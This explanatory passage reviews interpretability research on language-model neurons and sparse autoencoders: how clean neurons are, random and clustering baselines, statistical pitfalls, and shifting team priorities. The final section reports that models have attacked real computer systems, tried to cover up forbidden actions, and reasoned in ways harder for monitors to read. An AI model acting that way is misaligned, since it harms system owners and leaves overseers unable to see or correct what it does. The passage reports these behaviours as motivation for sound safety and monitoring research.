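Several researchers thought the reaction to Cammarata's essay had gone too far. In *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Chris Potts of Stanford calls the essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds it interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models. Cammarata agrees that some people have taken the claims too far, and that it's an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested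 in Cammarata's work.

The 90 percent figure is imprecise, as Cammarata says, because it depends on how weak an activation one includes. If a neuron's strongest activation is 10, a rule that includes everything above half the maximum stops at 5, while a rule that includes the top 1 percent of activations might go down to 2 and bring in other material. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which one rater might consider part of the same function and another a second function. For strong activations in the sets he examined more closely, Cammarata puts the share that aren't arbitrary mixtures closer to 97 percent, but those samples are small.

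Tools can also overcount the jobs a neuron does. Some apparently unrelated firings of the Titanic neuron came just before the word "boat", but the tool did not detect the connection because it analysed only the text before each firing.

A reply in StefanHex's thread questions whether the distinction between one concept and several is a property of the network. A detector of cat faces responds to kittens, lions and drawings of Garfield, and nobody calls it mixed. The cat-and-car unit looks clean once it is found to detect V shapes, but only because people have a concept of V shapes. A comment on the post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* makes a similar point with physics. A unit that tracked entropy would respond both to warming and to two gases mixing, and anyone who had never heard of entropy would call the unit mixed.

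This objection counts against both sides, since it implies that the early reports of mixed units depend on human categories as much as the recent reports of clean ones do. Judging a unit by its effects on later neurons partly avoids this problem. If those neurons treat two kinds of input identically, the network doesn't distinguish them, at least at that point.

The choice of text also matters. In the post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that descriptions should hold up on unusual inputs, because interpretability is supposed to help with unexpected behaviour. The author suggests testing on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, odd tokens that make models misbehave, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed in 2021 that a neuron's apparent meaning can change completely from one set of texts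 to another. A description that predicts a neuron's activity on ordinary text may not predict it on jailbreaks, where a safety team would most want it to.

### More neurons in larger models

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the measurement to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model has to keep per token to hold the rise in loss to the same 2.9 percent. In all four families of dense models, which have no experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. But the total number of neurons grew much faster than the share fell, so larger models needed more neurons per token.

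| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These numbers are much larger than the 200 neurons of the verb circuit, but the results are compatible. The verb circuit only had to preserve the choice between two forms of a verb, whereas here the model has to keep almost all of its ability to predict text.

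A larger model might use more neurons with narrower meanings, as Cammarata's larger image networks did, so a rising neuron count isn't evidence that the neurons are mixed. But having more neurons to account for makes it more work to explain a prediction completely, even if every neuron has a perfect label.

The study also found that Tigges and colleagues' figure of 7.8 percent excludes the model's "shared expert," which processes every token. They didn't remove any of its neurons. With those neurons counted, the model kept about 18 percent of its active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12 percent.

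Neurons in experts look unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sends them, meaning that their strongest activations there fall on few distinct tokens. In another check, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with k-means instead of the router in two mixture-of-experts models. The neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity in these models came from sorting the tokens first. For example, a neuron that responds to both cats and cars will look like a cat neuron if it receives only words about animals.

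One could answer that the router is part of the network, so a neuron that never receives inputs about cars responds to only one thing in practice. It would still be risky to assume that neurons in dense models are as clean as neurons in experts, although Cammarata's audits found the two roughly similar. Nobody has run the k-means check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, either, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

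### Where superposition might remain

Even if neurons are clean, other parts of a model could still use superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Superposition is more useful in the stream because many neurons write to the same few dimensions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the 14,336 neurons in each of 32 layers all write to a vector of 4,096 numbers. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that the burden of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. She also cites a Goodfire method that breaks a model's weights into parts. It found fewer active parts in the MLP blocks than there are neurons.

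If this is right, it may explain how both bodies of evidence can hold, since autoencoders trained on the residual stream could be solving a real problem there while the neurons next to it need no such treatment. It would also leave people who study neurons with the main problem described in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026). That paper still treats neurons as mixed, but the problem applies to clean parts as well. When many parts communicate through a small residual stream, the weights imply connections between unrelated parts. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many such connections went unused across millions of tokens. A researcher who reads a circuit straight from the weights could mistake them for real ones, which is a reason to trace circuits on actual inputs, as Arora, Wu and colleagues did.

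The strongest argument for superposition in the neurons themselves concerns memorisation. Heimersheim argues in StefanHex's thread that most memorisation is probably computation in superposition. To continue "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model has to detect "Michael", "Jordan" and "sport" together, and a model that stores more such facts than it has neurons can't have a separate neuron for each.

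Small trained networks support this less than they once seemed to. One appeared to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons, but *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces its advantage to an accidental mixing of inputs in the training task, and the advantage disappeared without the mixing. A model might also store many facts without putting unrelated ones in the same neuron. The neurons Shone and Dunlap identified for a fact mostly represented related concepts. A few thousand such concepts can combine in far more ways than there are neurons, although nobody has yet shown that these combinations account for everything a large model stores.

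## Which earlier checks were dropped, and which came back

In 2026, Tigges and colleagues compared neurons with random directions, a check that goes back at least to a 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues. Researchers seem to have dropped only some of the earlier checks when they took up sparse autoencoders. In the two 2023 papers that did most to establish the method, Cunningham and colleagues (*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*) and Bricken and colleagues both looked beyond top examples and measured effects on the output. One group used random directions and the other used labelled concepts, but neither tried clustering.

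Later researchers reintroduced most of the dropped checks. For example, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared trained autoencoders with partly random ones.

| Older practice | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues | Later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with a random or rotated basis | Random directions | No | Korznikov and colleagues |
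| Score against labelled concepts | No | Four atoms only | Gao and colleagues; AxBench |
| Read the whole range of activation | Yes | Yes | Never dropped |
| Measure the effect on the output | Yes | Yes | Never dropped |
| Try clustering first | No | No | Heimersheim; Rumbelow |

### Random directions and random dictionaries

Cunningham and colleagues included random directions among their baselines. In the residual stream of Pythia-70M, single units were no easier to explain than random directions. Dictionary atoms were much easier to explain than the baselines in the early layers. By layer 4, the directions found by independent component analysis were about as easy to explain as the atoms, and in the last layer the atoms had only a slight advantage.

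They also checked whether the comparison was fair, because an atom is active only above a threshold, whereas a principal component is active for half the space. Limiting how many components could be active at once reduced the atoms' lead only slightly.

Bricken and colleagues compared their atoms only with neurons. They would have learned little from Bau and colleagues' rotation test, because an autoencoder trained on a rotated layer can learn rotated atoms and give every input the same weights as before the rotation. A more useful test is to randomise the dictionary itself.

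Korznikov and colleagues did this on Gemma-2-2B with dictionaries of 73,728 atoms. In one version the atoms stay fixed at random directions, and only the encoder learns. In another the encoder's directions stay random while the atoms learn. In a third the atoms can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The summary figures for these baselines are close to those for fully trained autoencoders:

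| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting labelled concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted edits to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The third version, which matched trained autoencoders on interpretability, is less random than it sounds. An atom that starts at (1, 0) may move to (0.8, 0.6), which raises its cosine similarity with a feature at (0, 1) from 0 to 0.6, so it can learn a good deal about that feature. The results are stronger evidence against the scores than against the trained atoms, because the scores barely change with how much freedom the atoms had to learn.

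The same researchers built artificial activations of 100 numbers from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four autoencoder designs each explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three of them found only 7 to 9 percent of the features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, a top-k design, found 43 percent. When all the features were equally common, the top-k design found 99.9 percent, so the features could be recovered in that case, but the other three designs found almost none.

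### Labelled concepts

Bricken and colleagues tested four atoms against concepts that a program can recognise: Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences and base64. They scored each piece of text s by

log(P(s | concept) / P(s))

where P(s) is the probability of the text given the ordinary frequencies of its tokens. For DNA, they treated each letter as a random choice among A, C, G and T. A run of eight such letters then has a probability of (¼)⁸, or 1 in 65,536. If ordinary frequencies make the same run a one-in-a-billion event, it is about 15,000 times as likely under the DNA model, and its score is 9.6.

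The atoms' activations correlated with these scores at 0.80 for DNA, 0.74 for Arabic, 0.55 for Hebrew and 0.38 for base64. The researchers blame the low figure for base64 mostly on the test, which also accepts hexadecimal strings, even though those have their own atom. Network Dissection had the same difficulty with labels that didn't quite fit a unit. The researchers also hand-picked the four atoms because their concepts were easy to define. A program can't easily recognise text about fantasy games, for instance.

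Cunningham and colleagues used no labelled concepts, but Gao and colleagues at OpenAI were already testing autoencoders on specific concepts in 2024.

### The whole range and the output

Top examples had misled researchers often enough that both groups took precautions. Bricken and colleagues had a rater look at texts from each atom's whole range of activations, and found that the interpretations fit the stronger activations better. They suggest this may be because the atom lies at a slight angle to the real feature. For example, if the feature is (1, 0) and the atom is (0.98, 0.2), the atom also responds weakly to anything at (0, 1).

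Cunningham and colleagues rescored their atoms using only random texts. All the scores fell sharply, but the atoms still scored higher than the alternatives, especially in the early layers. They also plotted which tokens activated an atom at each activation strength. One atom responded mostly to apostrophes, and its weaker activations were for other punctuation. The unit that best represented apostrophes did so only when its activation was near its maximum.

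The same group measured effects on the output using sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to". They ran the model on a version with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", then copied the activations of a few atoms into the original run. They needed fewer atoms than principal components to shift the model's answer by a given amount. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage, which suggests that the advantage came from sparsity.

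Bricken and colleagues also gave the language model Claude a description of an atom or neuron and had it predict which tokens that unit would make more likely. Claude was right 74 percent of the time for atoms and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

### Clustering

Clustering is the clearest example of what both groups left out. Bricken and colleagues used it only to arrange their learned atoms on a map. They could not have known how well k-means would have done, and for more than a year the standard claim that autoencoders beat the alternatives was based on comparisons that did not include it.

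Clustering has also returned as part of other tools. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improvement to Anthropic's Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number later in the network changes when an earlier one changes slightly. The original lens averages these tables over many positions in the text, some of which add a lot of noise. The new version clusters a layer's activations, fits one table to each cluster and combines the tables using learned weights, which mostly discard the bad clusters. It revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

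### Autoencoders on untrained networks

A description of a network should depend on what the network has learned. La Rosa and colleagues had used untrained networks to find out which of their formulas were meaningless. Bricken and colleagues ran a similar control. They shuffled the entries within each of their transformer's weight matrices, which kept the values but destroyed their arrangement, and then trained an autoencoder on the shuffled network's activations.

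Many of the resulting atoms responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of contexts such as computer code, and the researchers could not interpret them. The researchers concluded that training gives activations a richer structure than the text alone does.

The scores in their appendix are less clear-cut. Human ratings favoured the trained network, but partly because the rating scale gives points for sensible effects on the output, which a shuffled network can't have. The shuffled network had the higher median on automated scores of the kind OpenAI introduced. These scores favour atoms that respond to only one token, such as "file", because they are very easy to describe and predict. Among atoms that responded to more than one token, the trained network did better, while the shuffled network's atoms scored about the same as ordinary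 mixed neurons.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) devoted a study to this control, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions of each.

- The ordinary trained model.
- A model with all its weights redrawn at random, keeping the mean and variance of each trained matrix.
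- The same, but with the trained token vectors left in place.
- The model as it stood before any training.
- The trained model, with a new random vector in place of each token every time it occurs.

For each version, the researchers trained autoencoders on several layers and had a language model describe 100 atoms from each. To test a description, they showed the language model texts with some tokens marked and asked whether the marks matched the atom's activations. In the largest model, scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. Only the last version, in which tokens have no consistent vectors, scored near chance. In the smallest models, the trained version scored higher.

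Heap and colleagues say that automated scores separated trained from random networks in Bricken and colleagues' study. That study's appendix reports the opposite for the median, so even the warning closest to Heap and colleagues' own result seems to have gone unnoticed.

They did find a measure that separates the networks. For each atom, they calculated how its activation is spread over different tokens:

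H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is token i's share of the atom's total activation in its strongest examples. An atom that responds only to "file" has an H of 0, and one that responds equally to four tokens has an H of 2. In trained models H rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In randomised models it was usually lower and did not rise this way. A high H doesn't by itself show that an atom represents something abstract, because H was highest in the version with inconsistent token vectors, which represented nothing meaningful.

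An untrained network can produce readable atoms because it passes on structure that is already in its input. Suppose an untrained layer turns every (x, y) from the toy layer into (2x + y, y). The cat moves from (1, 0) to (2, 0), the car from (1, 1) to (3, 1), and the cat on the car from (2, 1) to (5, 1), which is still the sum of the other two. An autoencoder could find the cat and the car as easily as before, although the layer has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random layers with a ReLU make their inputs look sparser, but they did not determine which effect matters more.

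Heap and colleagues caution that autoencoders may still capture things in trained transformers that random ones lack. Arguably, an autoencoder even describes a random network correctly, since such a network mostly represents token identity. Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess by Karvonen and colleagues, who found that autoencoders recovered much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. In language, a rare word is often a meaningful feature, but a useful idea in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, needn't be rare.

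The study does undermine treating a high average of automated scores as proof of learned features. The interventions on Bricken and colleagues' Arabic atom are stronger evidence, because adding a direction to a random network wouldn't make it write Arabic.

### A dead salmon in the scanner

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) places this result in a wider argument about statistics. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Parts of its brain seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures because the standard analysis did not correct for the number of tests. If someone tests 1,000 brain regions and accepts any result with a 5 percent probability of arising by chance, about 50 regions will pass even if none responds.

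The paper repeats the exercise on a BERT model with random weights, using 300 sentences from film reviews. Several directions in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on the activations did better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests should remove the correlations. The classifier's accuracy is harder to dismiss as chance, because random networks preserve information about their input. Researchers therefore need to compare a classifier's accuracy on a trained network with its accuracy on a random one, as well as with guessing.

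*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit alternatives. Researchers can use a fully random network, randomise a single block, rotate a layer or use a partly trained copy of the network. Each comparison tests something different. Randomising one block, for example, would help to show whether a feature comes from that block or was present before it.

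The paper also describes passing such tests as a low bar. A deeper problem, it says, is that several incompatible explanations may fit the same network equally well, as "cat plus car" and "dog plus twice cat" did in the toy layer. Comparing the layer with a random one would not show which explanation is right. Interventions can help, but the paper says that networks often have several pathways that can each produce the same behaviour, so a successful intervention can also support more than one explanation.

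### Two communities

*Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker et al., 2022) surveyed more than 300 works on the inner workings of networks, including research on disentanglement, which aims to make each unit of a network represent one separate factor. Casper, a co-author of the survey, argued in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023) that interpretability researchers concerned with AI safety had repeated older work on entanglement under the new names "polysemantic neurons" and "superposition".

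Saphra and Wiegreffe (*Mechanistic?*, 2024) explain the problem through the history of two communities. Researchers in natural language processing were already studying the insides of language models when a separate "mechanistic" community formed, with its own venues and vocabulary. Because the terms differ, a search for "polysemantic" won't find a paper that uses "entangled" instead. Much of the early work on sparse autoencoders appeared on online forums and Anthropic's own website, where researchers from the older community were less likely to see it.

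These venues had their own checks. Bricken and colleagues published their paper with comments from outsiders, including a replication by Neel Nanda. Nanda trained an autoencoder on a different one-layer model and found that many atoms were interpretable. But more than half of the autoencoder's atoms were very rarely active, and almost all of these had nearly the same encoder direction, which Nanda could not interpret.

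Casper's charge is only partly fair to the two founding papers. Bricken and colleagues credit the earlier dictionary learning on word vectors and transformers. They also discuss disentanglement, citing Räuker and colleagues' survey, but see it as a different problem. Disentanglement research usually looks for as many factors as a layer has dimensions, whereas superposition implies that there are more. Forcing each dimension to represent one factor would then, they argue, make a network discard features or mix some of them even more. Cunningham and colleagues also cite dictionary learning, including its use in neuroscience, but they cite neither disentanglement research nor Network Dissection.

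Another defence of leaving out the earlier checks is that the older methods, many of which relied on human labels or judgement, had not worked on large language models. This is a good reason to develop a new method, but a weaker one for dropping the checks. K-means runs on the same activations as an autoencoder, and an untrained control only requires training the autoencoder again on a network with scrambled weights. Disentanglement researchers had also studied when hidden factors can be recovered uniquely from data, a question that applies to autoencoders with any number of atoms.

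### From full decomposition to safety work

By the end of 2026, two of the best-known interpretability teams had turned away from the aim of understanding networks completely, which had made complete dictionaries attractive. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving practical problems directly. A year later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic. That team's main aim had been to break networks into interpretable parts and work out how the parts interact. It now gives more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to studying how models think at other levels of detail.

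Lindsey gives several reasons. Developers have monitored models largely by reading their outputs and written reasoning, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so developers need to find out why.

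Which checks matter most depends on what the tool is for. A team that wants to catch misbehaviour can count the cases a tool catches that reading the model's reasoning would miss. It can do this whether or not the tool's parts are the network's true features. But according to Lindsey, incident investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and an investigator who finds one plausible answer still has to rule out others that fit the same activations.
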